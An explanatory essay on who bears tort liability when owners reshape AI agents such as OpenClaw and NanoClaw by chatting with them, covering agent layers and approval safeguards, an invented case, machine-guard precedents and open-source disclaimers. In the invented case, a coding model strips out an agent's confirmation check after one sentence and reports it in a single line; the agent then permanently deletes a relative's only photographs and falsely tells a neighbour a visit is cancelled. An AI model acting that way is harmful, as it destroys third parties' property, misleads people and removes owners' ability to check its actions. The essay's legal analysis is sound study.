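# Who is responsible when users change their AI agents by talking to them

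## How a conversation changes an agent, and the legal terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions on a person's behalf, such as sending messages, keeping a calendar or deleting files. The model only produces text. A program around it, the agent software, turns that text into actions by giving the model tools, a memory and permissions. Until recently, anyone who wanted an agent to behave differently had to edit its settings or code, or have a programmer do it. Coding models, which write and edit code in response to requests in ordinary language, can now make those changes. An owner can type "stop sending me summaries at night" into a chat window, and a model will rewrite the file that controls the summaries.

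A lasting change of this kind is a modification by conversation. It overlaps with self-modification, in which an agent changes its own instructions, settings or code, whether or not anyone asked. Both are awkward for tort law, under which people claim compensation for harm, because several parties are involved. A user with no technical knowledge expresses a wish, one company's model carries it out, and someone else supplied the program that is altered. Who should pay if the agent then causes damage depends in large part on which part of the agent the conversation changed.

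### The layers of an agent

Two open-source programs, OpenClaw and NanoClaw, show most of what users can change. Both keep much of an agent's character in ordinary text files. Researchers at Northeastern University's Bau Lab, who run several OpenClaw agents, point out in *OpenClaw AI Agents* that an agent can read, edit and extend any of these files, and that its edits take effect without any further technical step.

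Memory is the lightest layer, consisting of notes that the agent software saves and later feeds back to the model. OpenClaw keeps a daily log and a long-term file of selected notes, MEMORY.md. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the long-term file belongs only in the owner's private sessions. A caution saved there, such as "never write to the neighbours without asking me", is therefore missing when the agent answers in a group chat. NanoClaw agents may edit their memory freely, and NanoClaw's *Agent self-modification* acknowledges that these edits leave no approval trail.

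An instruction file has more influence, because the model receives it in every session. OpenClaw has SOUL.md for persona and boundaries and AGENTS.md for working rules; NanoClaw's equivalent is instructions.prepend.md. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that in the Hermes agent, an edit to SOUL.md takes effect only when the next session starts, while a temporary personality lasts for the current session and changes no file. By default, OpenClaw truncates instruction files longer than 20,000 characters, so the model may never receive part of a very long rulebook.

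Skills are add-ons, often written by third parties, that give an agent instructions or code for a new ability. An edit to an OpenClaw skill can take effect on the agent's next turn. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises owners to treat skill folders as trusted code and to restrict who can modify them.

Unlike everything described above, a permission is a setting that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model writes. A sentence in an instruction file only influences what the model attempts, and the model may misread or ignore it. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. A user's request to "stop asking me" might lead to a new sentence in SOUL.md, which leaves any enforced check in place, or to a changed permission, which removes it.

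The source code is below the permissions and contains the checks. The model's weights are at the bottom. These are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Chatting with an agent does not normally change them. A commercial model's maker keeps the weights on its own servers, and retraining a downloadable model takes data and computing time. Users who are unhappy with a model usually switch to another.

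| Layer | How long a change lasts | Could a non-programmer see it? | Could a non-programmer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Until someone edits or deletes the note | Yes, if she knows where the file is | Yes, by editing the text; NanoClaw keeps no earlier versions unless the owner makes backups |
| Instruction file | Every session, until the next edit | Yes; OpenClaw displays these files in its settings screen | Yes, by retyping; the old wording survives only if someone saved a version |
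| Skills | Until someone removes them | Partly, since instructions and code sit side by side | Often, but not where a skill has rewritten the program |
| Permissions | For one command, one session or indefinitely, depending on the setting | Usually, through a menu | Usually, if she knows which setting changed |
| Source code | Until another edit or a conflicting update | Hardly, except by asking a model to explain it | Only with help, and most easily from a saved version |
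| Model weights | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | No | No, though she can choose a different model |

### OpenClaw: an agent with access to its own code

Peter Steinberger built the first version of OpenClaw in an hour in late 2025 by connecting WhatsApp to a coding model. For a long time, owners could install it only by downloading the source code and building the program, so they had the code on the same computer as the agent. In a 2026 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for OpenClaw*), Steinberger says he made the agent "very aware" of its own source code, its documentation and the model it runs on. A user who disliked something could say so, "and then the agent would just modify its own software." He had hardly planned this, and it grew out of his habit of telling the agent to read its source code and find the bug.

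"Aware" here means only that OpenClaw points the model to the folders that hold the documentation and source code, or to the public copy online if the code is not on the machine. As a result, Steinberger says, people who had never written software sent him a stream of proposed code changes, which he calls "prompt requests". He also met the owner of a design agency who had acquired about 25 small web services this way and did not know how they worked.

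The extent of the self-rewriting is less clear. In *Making OpenClaw Self-Aware*, the pseudonymous blogger lispmeister reports that OpenClaw readily changes its skills, settings and memory but does not reliably rewrite its core code without supervision. The two accounts are compatible because Steinberger describes an agent editing code when a person asks, while the blogger doubts that it can run the whole cycle of diagnosis, repair and testing alone.

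The maintainers have since introduced a more formal procedure for changing settings. Suppose an owner tells her agent on Telegram to stop asking before it runs commands. The agent has no tool for changing settings directly, so it passes the request to a second, built-in setup agent. That agent's model translates the request into one of a fixed list of operations, in this case giving a named setting a new value. Ordinary code then looks up the permissions of the session that made the request.

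OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* lists four levels, shown on screen as "Read only", "Ask me", "Auto-review" and "Full access". In a full-access session, the software applies permitted changes without asking anyone. In a restricted session, it normally needs a person's approval, and on Telegram or WhatsApp it asks the owner in the chat. She must press a button or type a specific command. A plain "yes" does not count, and the request expires after ten minutes. If she approves, the software validates the new setting, saves it and records the change in a history. A model cannot automatically approve an increase in its own permissions.

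This approval step is a serious safeguard, but a lay user could easily misjudge it. The button is labelled "Allow once". "Once" means one proposal, which may be a permanent change, including one that lets the agent make further changes without approval. For settings changes, the history records which setting changed but not the old and new values. The procedure covers only settings, and the agent's file tools can reach other parts of the computer unless the owner has switched on a sandbox, which confines the agent to a sealed-off area.

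An agent may have no check to remove. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an agent on an ordinary computer runs commands without a prompt by default, so if an owner sees confirmation requests, she or someone else has usually chosen a stricter setting. Those prompts cover only commands. Messages have separate controls, and by default an agent with the messaging tool can write to other conversations and other messaging services. An owner may therefore believe that her agent always "asks before it acts" when it asks before deletions but not before sending messages.

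### NanoClaw: a program that expects rewriting

Gavriel Cohen wrote NanoClaw partly in reaction to OpenClaw, which has nearly half a million lines of code. NanoClaw is small and, by design, has no configuration files. Instead, each owner makes a personal copy and tells Claude Code what to change. The project's introductory page gives sample requests, such as changing the word that wakes the agent or adding a morning greeting, and describes the code as "small enough that Claude can safely modify it."

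Skills work differently in NanoClaw than in OpenClaw. *NanoClaw has no features (and that's a good thing)* (Cohen, 2026) explains that a NanoClaw skill consists of written instructions and sample code that teach the coding model how to alter the owner's copy. The model merges the sample into the existing code and resolves any conflicts. Anyone can contribute a skill. Two people who run the same skill can end up with different programs, neither of which the skill's author has seen.

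For wishes that no existing skill covers, the owner types /customize. NanoClaw's *Customize* sets out four steps:

1. The coding model asks questions until the request is clear.
2. It plans the change and works out which files to edit. A request about tone might need only the instruction file, while one about which messages wake the agent leads into the source code.
3. It makes the edits.
4. It runs the relevant build and tests, and tells the owner whether the program needs a restart.

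At each step the owner gets an explanation of what the model is doing and a request for confirmation before it changes anything. She therefore has several chances to object, but only to a description of the change, because she cannot read the change itself.

Two texts of the skill differ on who tests a change. In one, the software runs tests. In the other, a copy that NanoClaw users can install from a public directory, the last step is to tell the user how to verify the result. The two texts may belong to different versions. The difference matters a lot to a user who cannot program, because under the second text she has to do the testing herself. Cohen argues that owners of a small program can read and audit all of it, which is true of those who can program. Other owners can follow the project's advice and have Claude Code walk them through the code, but then they rely on the model that made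 the edit to explain it.

NanoClaw distinguishes changes the owner makes from outside, using /customize, from changes an agent may make to itself. The agent works in a container, a walled-off compartment of the computer, where it can rewrite its memory and standing instructions without permission. To install software packages or connect new tools, it must send a request to an administrator, who approves or rejects it on a card. In a household, the administrator is probably the same person who asked for the change. The agent cannot edit its own source code. According to NanoClaw's *Self Customize*, requests for such edits go to a separate builder agent that keeps the changes small enough to review.

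Undoing a change is harder than making one. An administrator can list and remove approved packages and tools, but has to use terminal commands rather than ask in the chat. The maintainers promise that changes will survive updates if the owner has a coding agent repackage them as skills, but NanoClaw's customizing guide excludes direct edits to the program's core from that promise. The update command can restore the previous state when an update fails its health checks. As NanoClaw describes them, those checks establish that the program starts and responds, so a copy that has lost its confirmation prompt would pass.

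### An invented case: Maria's agent

In this invented case, Maria cannot program but has an agent at home that handles her messages, her calendar and the files on a drive she shares with her brother. The agent's software contains a confirmation check that makes it wait for her approval before it deletes a file or sends a message. Maria finds this tiresome and tells the agent to stop asking before it acts. A coding model finds the check in the source code, removes it and reports in one line that the agent will no longer ask. Maria does not look at the code and would not be able to judge it.

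A week later, while clearing space on the drive, the agent deletes the only copy of her brother's archive of family photographs. The same day it tells a neighbour that a plumber's visit has been cancelled. This is false, and the neighbour pays for a second plumber he did not need.

The two losses are different in law. The brother has lost data, some of it irreplaceable, while the neighbour has lost only money. Courts in many countries are less willing to compensate purely financial loss than damage to property. Neither man chose the software or agreed to its licence.

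Three variants of the case change who stands behind the agent:

- **Volunteers.** Maria downloaded the agent software free of charge from a project that unpaid volunteers maintain, and runs it on her own computer.
- **Hosted service.** Maria pays a monthly fee to a company that runs the agent on its own servers, updates it and provides the chat window in which she asked for the change. Her brother's photographs are in an online storage account that she has connected to the agent.
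- **Sharing.** Maria starts with the volunteers' software and puts her changed version online because she thinks others will like it. A stranger installs it without knowing that the check is missing, and his agent deletes files of his own.

### Who might have to answer

Maria is the obvious defendant because she asked for the change and kept using the agent afterwards. She may also be the least able to pay, which gives her brother and the neighbour a reason to look for other defendants.

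The model maker trained the model that removed the check. It may also have supplied the model that later deleted the photographs, since NanoClaw by default uses Anthropic's Claude both to edit the program and to run the agent. In other set-ups, the two models come from different companies, whose positions differ because one company's model removed the check and the other's deleted the photographs.

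The maintainer of the agent software decided what the program would allow. Some maintainers are companies rather than volunteers. NanoCo, which maintains NanoClaw, advertises that it has raised $12 million, though anyone can take and alter the code for free. If a skill guided the edit, the skill's author, who may be anonymous, could also be responsible. A hosting company may only rent out a computer, as Fly.io did for the Bau Lab's agents, or it may run the entire service, as in the hosted variant of Maria's case. The more of the agent a host controls, the easier it is to argue that the host should have prevented the harm.

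### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have, and caused the harm by doing so. Because the standard depends on the defendant's role, a court would compare Maria with a sensible user rather than a sensible software engineer. It is unsettled how much a sensible user understands about what "stop asking" will do.

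Under strict liability, a manufacturer that sells a defective product can owe compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Strict liability for products generally falls on those who supply them as a business, so it is unlikely to apply to volunteers or to Maria. Whether software counts as a product has long been disputed.

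American lawyers usually sort defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a corrupted copy of a program that lacks a check the other copies have. A design defect affects every copy, since the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, often because a safer one was available at acceptable cost. A warning defect is a missing or poor instruction about a risk that users would not otherwise recognise. Courts generally ask whether the defect existed when the product left the maker's hands, so the maker can raise an alteration after the sale as a defence. Maria's agent had its confirmation check when she got it, so her brother would have to argue that the original design was defective, perhaps because a single chat message could remove the check.

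Causation has two parts. The first is factual, and asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. With the check in place, the program would have asked Maria before deleting the photographs. She might have refused, or she might have tapped "approve" out of habit, as people do with prompts they see twenty times a day. If she would have approved, removing the check made no difference. The second part is how far responsibility extends. Courts do not hold people liable for every remote consequence of their acts, and a later act by somebody else can break the chain of causation, particularly if nobody could have foreseen it.

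Shared fault means that the injured person was also careless or that there were several wrongdoers. If the injured person was careless, most courts reduce the compensation in proportion, although a handful of American states deny compensation altogether in negligence cases. A defendant would certainly point out that the brother kept no second copy of his photographs. As an example of several wrongdoers, suppose a court values the brother's loss at $10,000 and finds Maria 60 percent responsible and the maintainer 40 percent. If each defendant owes only its own share, the brother can collect $6,000 from Maria and $4,000 from the maintainer, and if Maria has no money, he does not receive her share. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $10,000 from the maintainer, who must then try to recover $6,000 from Maria.

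## Altered machines: how American courts divided blame between maker and modifier, 1965 to 2014

The closest precedents for Maria's case involve factory and farm machines. From the 1960s on, people who lost hands or arms to machinery sued the manufacturers, who often replied that an owner had removed the guard after the sale. Courts in different states gave that defense different weight, and the differences persist because American product liability is mostly state law.

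### The rule of 1965

Most of these decisions start from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A restatement is a model statement of the law that has no force until a court adopts it. Courts in most states adopted section 402A or something close to it, and the Illinois Supreme Court did so in 1965. The section makes a business strictly liable for physical harm caused by a product it sold in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. A product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect.

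The section applies only if the seller expects the product to reach the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold" and the product does arrive that way. Sawing off a guard is clearly a substantial change. It is less clear how the condition applies when the seller expects someone to saw off the guard.

American judges still disagree about whether software is a product. Even if a court accepts that it is, liability is limited to physical harm, so the neighbour could not recover the fee he wasted on a plumber. Maria's brother would have to persuade the court that deleted photographs are damaged property.

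### A hole in the safety gate

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, gave manufacturers a powerful defence in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked for about three weeks at Plastic Jewel Parts, where he ran a machine that formed hot plastic between two halves of a mould. The maker, Reed-Prentice, had covered the moulding area with a metal gate with a Plexiglas window, wired so that the mould could close only while the gate was shut. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads directly onto a nylon cord, but the gate got in the way, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. Workers could then reach through the shut gate while the machine ran, and in October 1971 the mould closed on Robinson's hand.

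Reed-Prentice knew about the holes. Its representatives had seen them on two machines at the plant, and the company had written to Plastic Jewel to complain about the missing part of the window and refuse any change to the gate. Judge Fuchsberg noted in his dissent that this was the fourth such machine Reed-Prentice had sold to Plastic Jewel, and that an expert had described two remedies. The machine was priced at $28,000. Controls that kept both of the operator's hands busy would have cost $200, and a gate that moved vertically would have cost $400 to $500. The jury assigned 40 percent of the responsibility to Reed-Prentice and the rest to the employer.

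The Court of Appeals dismissed the claim anyway. It judged the machine by its condition when it left the maker, and found it safe then because an intact gate would have made the accident impossible. The court said manufacturers must allow for unintended uses they could foresee, such as someone prying open a can with a screwdriver. But a maker is not responsible when a buyer deliberately defeats a safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been", since otherwise it would be insuring buyers against their own decisions. Lawyers call this the substantial modification defence. It applies to claims of negligence as well as strict liability, so volunteers could try to use it too.

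Fuchsberg would have upheld the verdict on the ground that Reed-Prentice was careless to sell the machine at all, given what it knew about this buyer. The classic example of such carelessness is handing a loaded gun to a boy.

Under the majority's reasoning, the maintainer of Maria's agent software has a good defence. The program arrived with a working check, and she removed it for her own convenience, much as Plastic Jewel did with the window. Showing that the project's forum was full of owners asking how to stop the prompts would not help her brother. Fuchsberg's approach would help him more, but Reed-Prentice had visited its customer's plant, whereas a volunteer who puts code online usually does not know who downloads it.

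### A guard that comes off

Six years later the same court limited the defence. Pablo Lopez was operating a forklift in a warehouse in June 1975 when a large roll of paper fell on his head and left him quadriplegic. The forklift had come with an overhead guard, but the manufacturer, Clark Equipment, said employees of Lopez's company had removed it on the company's instructions. Clark relied on *Robinson* to ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

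In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985), New York's intermediate court, the Appellate Division, held that a jury could find that work without the guard was one of a forklift's intended purposes, because the guard came off easily and the forklift was more versatile without it. The Court of Appeals agreed in a very short opinion, *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986). It contrasted detaching a removable guard with cutting a hole in a gate, and noted evidence that Clark, the forklift's maker, had purposely made it usable without the guard.

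Both courts held only that a jury should decide whether a forklift with a removable guard was reasonably safe. Neither found Clark liable. According to the dissent in the Appellate Division, Lopez proposed an interlock that would keep the lift from rising above the operator's head while the guard was off.

An agent sold as changeable resembles both machines. OpenClaw's approval step is a removable guard, since the maintainers built the program to run with or without it, and an owner can switch to "Full access" without destroying anything. If the coding model had only changed such a setting, Maria's brother could rely on *Lopez*. But it deleted a check from the source code, which the maintainer would compare to the hole in the window.

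The maintainer's comparison is weaker for a project such as NanoClaw, which tells owners to change the code and supplies a command for doing it. Both of the Appellate Division's reasons apply there, because one sentence in a chat removes the check and an agent that does not wait for answers gets more done. Still, a general invitation to alter a program is not evidence that its maker meant it to run without this particular check. The brother's lawyer would look for something more specific, such as documentation that treats running without confirmations as normal use, or a sample request like the one Maria typed. If the lawyer found such evidence, the case would probably belong with *Lopez* and go to a jury; otherwise, a judge could well follow *Robinson* and dismiss the design claim.

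A project that provides a switch for turning off the check, records its use and lets owners turn the check back on exposes itself to a trial under *Lopez*. A project that provides no switch and leaves owners to hack out the check can invoke *Robinson*, even though owners are probably safer with the switch. A jury can take that into account because it weighs the design as a whole. An agent could also have its own version of the interlock in *Lopez*, which might let it move files but not erase them while confirmations are off. But the maintainer would have to pay for a trial before a jury could consider these protections.

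### What a warning would have to say

A manufacturer that defeats a claim of defective design can still be liable for failing to warn. According to Judge Calabresi's account in the first federal opinion in the case, Luis Liriano was 17 and had been in his job for a week when a commercial meat grinder severed his right hand and lower forearm in September 1993. The manufacturer, Hobart, had sold the grinder in or before 1961 with a guard that kept hands away from the grinding mechanism. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, found in the court filings that three rivets held the guard on, and that it apparently stayed there for more than thirty years. Liriano's employer, the grocery store Super Associated, removed it a few weeks before the accident, for reasons nobody recorded. The grinder carried no warning against running it without the guard. Hobart had begun to put such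 a warning on new grinders in 1962, and later learned that some buyers were forcing the guards off.

The trial judge dismissed every claim except failure to warn. On appeal, the federal court asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, whether that claim could survive when the substantial modification defence had defeated the design claim. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the Court of Appeals said yes. A tamper-proof machine is expensive and perhaps impossible to design, but a warning label is cheap, and a manufacturer is well placed to find out what owners do to its machines. For the same reason, a manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale can have a duty to warn of it.

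A maker does not have to warn of a danger so obvious that a warning would add nothing. A person who helped remove a safety device with an obvious purpose will also have trouble blaming an injury on the lack of a warning label.

In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1999), Hobart argued that the danger of putting a hand into a meat grinder is as plain as any. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the case close but upheld the verdict against the company. It recalled an 1898 decision in which Oliver Wendell Holmes ruled against a woman who had fallen into a coal hole beside a Boston street, reasoning that a heap of coal on the sidewalk is a sign that there may be a hole for it. A dissenting judge had objected that it was dark and that the woman had just come from Spain, where she had never seen coal delivered that way. Later courts have mostly sided with the dissenter.

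The Second Circuit also distinguished warning people of a danger from telling them about a safer alternative. A driver can see for herself that a road is steep, but she may still need a sign to learn that there is a flatter one. A jury could therefore find that some people who grind meat do not know that guards exist, and that Hobart should have told them.

The jury assigned 5 percent of the blame to Hobart, 95 percent to the employer and none to Liriano. The trial judge considered it unreasonable to assign Liriano none, and on a partial retrial limited to his fault, a jury put his share at one third. The two companies' percentages apply only to the remaining two thirds. On a loss of $90,000, Liriano would bear $30,000, Hobart $3,000 and the employer $57,000. Under joint and several liability, Hobart might have to pay more than its share.

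Bowbeer, a company lawyer at 3M, and Killoran, in private practice, objected that the court let the jury infer, without direct evidence, that a label would have prevented the accident. Liriano could not read English, and an earlier label telling users to keep their fingers out had disappeared from the grinder by 1993. These are fair points about Liriano himself, though a supervisor or colleague might have read a label. New York courts have still kept design and warning claims separate. In *Gian v Cincinnati Inc* (2005), a worker's foot hit the switch of a metal press while he was changing a part, and the press crushed his hand. His employer had used several different foot switches since 1965. The Appellate Division dismissed the design claim but let the warning claim proceed, partly because the maker had not shown that the worker knew of two safer ways to change the part.

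The obvious part of the danger for Maria is that an agent told to stop asking will act without her approval. The coding model's one-line report covered only that, so it resembles the sign about the steep grade. She may not have known how much the check covered, from a routine reply about the plumber to the permanent deletion of a folder, or that she could have had fewer interruptions and kept the important ones. A useful warning would explain that the agent will now erase files and send messages in her name without showing her first, and would offer to keep the check for deletions and for messages that cancel something. It would appear after her request and before the edit, while she can still decide. A paragraph in the installation guide comes too early to do much good.

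The maintainer cannot easily get such a warning to Maria, because it takes no part in the conversation. It can write a note next to the check in the source code, but she will learn of the note only if the coding model passes it on. A comment in the code is about as useful to her as an English label was to Liriano. The model maker can warn her more easily, since its product writes the replies she reads.

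New York law gives the maintainer some reason to think about the model as well. In 2016 the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn about using its product with another company's when its product needs the other one to work as intended. Agent software needs a model to work at all. The National Law Review's *How Far Is Too Far?*, an article on the decision, raised the possibility that a car battery maker might next be held responsible for another company's defective jumper cables.

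It also matters who suffers the loss. If the agent had deleted Maria's own photographs, her part in removing the check would count heavily against any claim she made. Her brother took no part in removing it, but he has to argue that Maria would have kept the check for deletions if she had been properly warned, and a court may or may not presume this in his favour. In the sharing variant, the stranger who installs Maria's version is much closer to Liriano, because he is using a machine from which somebody else has removed the guard. A start-up warning that the confirmation check is missing would help him a great deal. The original maintainer could build that warning into the program, but the coding model's edits might remove it.

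### A guard that wears out

Peter Smith, a grape farmer, drilled 1,000 to 2,000 post holes a year with a tractor-driven digger. A plastic shield covered a rotating joint near the gearbox. The shield sometimes hit the ground and tore loose, and Smith bolted it back on with larger and larger washers until, after about four years, it would no longer hold. A new shield cost $40 and took no more than half an hour to fit, but Smith did not buy one because he expected it to break too. In October 2004 he lent the digger to a friend. The friend's 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, held the gearbox steady while he dug holes for a fence. The exposed joint caught her jacket, and the machine severed her right arm above the elbow.

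A jury awarded her about $8.8 million and assigned 35 percent of the responsibility to the distributor, 30 percent to the manufacturer, 30 percent to Smith, 3 percent to the stepfather and 2 percent to the dealer. The distributor and the dealer argued that *Robinson* should have ended the case before trial, but the Court of Appeals disagreed in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). A defendant who relies on the modification defence must first show that the product was safe when sold, and an injured person can answer with evidence that the safety device was itself badly designed. Bowers had such evidence. The shield's maker had frozen one and hit it once with a weight, and had pushed one sideways with 270 pounds of force. Nobody had tested the effect of repeated contact with the ground, although one engineer admitted that such contact happened in field trials. The case also differed from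 *Robinson* because Smith had thrown away a guard that no longer protected anyone, while Plastic Jewel had bypassed a working one to suit itself.

One judge dissented on grounds that are hard to dismiss. He argued that the accident could not have happened with the shield in place, and that a defence limited to manufacturers whose original design was beyond reproach protects those who hardly need it. He also suspected the jury of looking for the defendant with the most money. The majority replied that it had preserved the core of *Robinson*, under which foreseeability is irrelevant when somebody deliberately disables a sound safety feature. Lower courts took this reply seriously. The New York Appellate Digest (2015) reports a later case in which a forklift's owner had disabled a safety switch, and the court dismissed the product claim against the manufacturer but let the negligence claim against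 the owner proceed.

Maria's brother could try to argue that the confirmation check was like a shield that wears out. If it interrupted Maria as often for adding a calendar entry as for deleting a folder, an expert might testify that habit had made it useless well before she removed it, and that the maintainer never measured how owners responded to it. But the check still worked and would have stopped the agent and let Maria decide, whereas Smith's shield was no longer usable. To use *Hoover*, the brother would need evidence that the prompts were unreasonably designed, such as records of owners approving nearly everything within a second, and Maria's irritation alone would not be enough.

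### States that ask whether the maker could foresee the change

The New Jersey Supreme Court took a different view of the same kind of accident in *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984). Manuel Soler worked on a die-casting machine that originally required the operator to press a button before each cycle. His employer had added a trip wire that restarted the machine as each finished part fell, and a safety gate, which the manufacturer had never provided. Soler reached in to free a jammed part and the machine closed on his hand.

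The court defined a substantial alteration as one that changes the product's design or function and also affects the danger of using it. A jury could find that the trip wire met this definition. But the original machine had no gate and no interlock to cut the power, and if this defect contributed to the accident, the manufacturer was still liable even though the alteration contributed too. A manufacturer may also be liable for the alteration itself if it could have foreseen a dangerous alteration and could have prevented it or reduced the danger.

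The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected *Robinson* by name in a companion case decided the same day, *Brown v. United States Stove Co* (1984). The owner of a gas heater had removed its safety devices about fifteen years before the accident, and was running it at roughly 100 times the intended pressure when it flared up and set Fred Brown's clothes on fire. Brown's expert testified that people in the gas trade knew that such heaters were treated this way. The maker had used an ordinary right-handed thread, which anyone could unscrew, and the expert thought a left-handed thread would have made removal much harder for a few pennies more. The maker replied that standard parts kept repairs cheap. The court found the maker's argument on practicality stronger, but held that a jury should decide whether the design was defective. The test is what a manufacturer could reasonably have anticipated from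 its industry's general experience, whether or not this manufacturer did. New Jersey's model jury instructions still include that test.

Other states fall between these positions. In Illinois, according to an outline by the law firm Reminger (2023), a maker is not liable for an alteration it could not foresee. An Arizona statute similarly protects a defendant if a later alteration caused the accident and was not reasonably foreseeable. Rhode Island's statute protects the maker if a later alteration was a substantial cause of the harm, with no exception for foreseeable alterations. The *Robinson* majority cited both statutes in support, although Arizona's test might not have helped a company that had seen the holes.

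The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) treats misuse and alteration as facts that bear on whether the design was defective, what caused the harm and how to divide responsibility for it, rather than as a separate defence. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under the official comments, courts should consider foreseeable alterations when they compare designs.

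Under any test that depends on foreseeability, Maria's brother could easily show that the alteration was foreseeable, because the project publishes instructions for altering its program. He would then have to show that a practicable design would have prevented or reduced the loss, and the arguments would resemble those in the dispute about threads. The maintainer would argue that plain, editable code lets owners repair and adapt their agents cheaply. The brother would ask for the equivalent of a left-handed thread, perhaps a check that the owner can remove only by typing a command outside the chat.

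Under *Soler*, he has another argument that has little to do with the check. The agent permanently erased the only copy of the photographs. If a reasonable design would have kept deleted files for a while, the program had that fault both before and after Maria's changes, and the maintainer could be liable for it alongside her. The same reasoning covers an agent that never had a confirmation check. The maintainer has to defend the original design because there was no check for a user to alter.

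### How an agent differs from a machine

In most of these cases, the victim's employer had removed the guard. American workers injured on the job receive workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance benefit, and generally cannot sue their employer in tort, so the manufacturer is often the only defendant left. The *Robinson* court acknowledged this but refused to expand the manufacturer's duty because of it. Maria has no such immunity, so her brother can sue her for requesting the change, which weakens his case for holding the maintainer liable. In *Hoover*, the case closest to hers, the owner made his own choice about a guard and the victim had no part in it. The jury assigned the owner less than a third of the responsibility, but only after proof that the shield was defective, and Maria's brother may have no equivalent proof.

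Plastic Jewel cut a hole that defeated the purpose of the machine's safety gate, and Reed-Prentice objected in writing. Agent maintainers, by contrast, advertise alteration as a reason to choose their software. *Robinson* rests partly on the idea that a maker should not have to monitor how buyers adapt its product. That idea is less persuasive when the maker supplies the means of adaptation and recommends them. A court could accept this and still distinguish between changing an agent's tone and removing its safety checks. NanoClaw's sample requests concern a wake word and a morning greeting, and a maintainer whose examples were all of that kind could argue that it never invited anyone to alter the safety checks.

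The biggest difference is who determined the details of the change. Somebody at Plastic Jewel decided where to cut the hole and how large to make it. The Court of Appeals described a third party "consciously bypassing built-in safety features" and attributed the result to the employer's wilful choice. Maria wanted fewer interruptions, but the coding model located the check, interpreted her sentence as requiring its deletion and determined how much to delete. If she had been complaining about calendar prompts and the model removed the check on deletions as well, it is hard to call the wider change her conscious choice. *Robinson* applies more strongly to her case the closer her words are to what the model did.

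The defence may not be available in the hosted variant. The rule covers changes made after a product leaves the maker's possession and control, and a company that runs Maria's agent on its own servers still has both. If a customer made the request through the company's own chat window and the company's own system rewrote the program, the company would have to argue that the customer's sentence counts as a third party's alteration.

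Nobody altered the coding model. Maria used it as its maker intended, to edit software, so *Robinson* would not help its maker in a suit over the model's design. As with any tool in ordinary use, a court would ask whether the model was reasonably safe for editing programs that contain safety checks, and whether a practicable alternative, such as pausing for a clear confirmation before removing a check, would have prevented the loss. The maker's best defense is causation, because Maria asked for the check to be removed and might well have confirmed the request.

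## "As is": what open-source disclaimers do and do not exclude

Maintainers who give agent software away have a defence that does not depend on what anyone did to the program afterwards. The common open-source licences disclaim liability for harm. OpenClaw's licence, the MIT License, does this in two sentences. How well those sentences protect the maintainers depends on who sues, for what kind of loss, and how badly the maintainers behaved.

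### Why free software comes without promises

In the 1960s, computer makers supplied programs with their machines, usually including the source code, and users shared them freely. *Open Source, Free Software, and Contractual Issues* (González de Alaiza Cardona, 2007) describes how companies later began to sell programs separately and stopped handing over the source code, and how Congress extended the Copyright Act to software in 1980. Programmers who still wanted others to copy and alter their work had to grant permission in writing.

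The license that granted permission to use the software was also an obvious place to address liability. The law does not assume that people give up their right to sue because they paid nothing, as the licensing lawyer Mitchell (2016) points out in *The MIT License, Line by Line*, so developers who wanted protection from lawsuits had to ask for it.

Gomulkiewicz (1999), in *How Copyleft Uses License Rights to Succeed*, explained why open-source programmers wanted disclaimers. They donate their time and earn only a reputation among their peers. Few would do so if they risked a multi-million-dollar class action, and many could not afford to defend even a suit they won. Without disclaimers, only people with insurance or lawyers could safely contribute. Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, warned that programmers who lost the right to disclaim warranties would "stop contributing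 free software to the world."

Gomulkiewicz, then a senior lawyer at Microsoft, was arguing for a proposed uniform law that would also have upheld the standard terms of companies that charge for software. His point about unpaid labour is a good one, but it does not justify upholding those companies' terms.

### What the two licences refuse

The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the software if every copy keeps the licence text. The software is supplied "as is", without warranty. A warranty is a promise about quality, either express (made by the supplier) or implied (read into a sale by law). Two of the implied warranties named in the licence matter here: merchantability, a promise that goods are of ordinary quality and fit for their ordinary use, and fitness for a particular purpose, a promise that they suit a need for which the buyer is relying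 on the seller.

Under the next clause, the authors and copyright holders are not liable for "any claim, damages or other liability", whether in contract, tort or otherwise. The clause extends to the "use or other dealings in the Software", and the permitted dealings include modification. If Maria sued the maintainers over her own lost files, they would argue that the clause covers the loss because it followed from her change.

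The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License* 2.0 (2004), another common choice, is longer and more carefully worded. Section 7 makes the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether the program is suitable, and says she assumes the risks of exercising the permissions the licence grants. Those permissions include making altered versions, so the user alters the program at her own risk. Section 8 adds that no contributor is "liable to You for damages", where "You" means the person or organisation using the licence's permissions.

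Unlike the MIT license, Apache also limits its exclusion of liability, which applies "unless required by applicable law (such as deliberate and grossly negligent acts)". This gives users no new rights, since a contract cannot override mandatory law anyway. It may help the authors, because a court could be more willing to uphold a limited exclusion than a blanket one.

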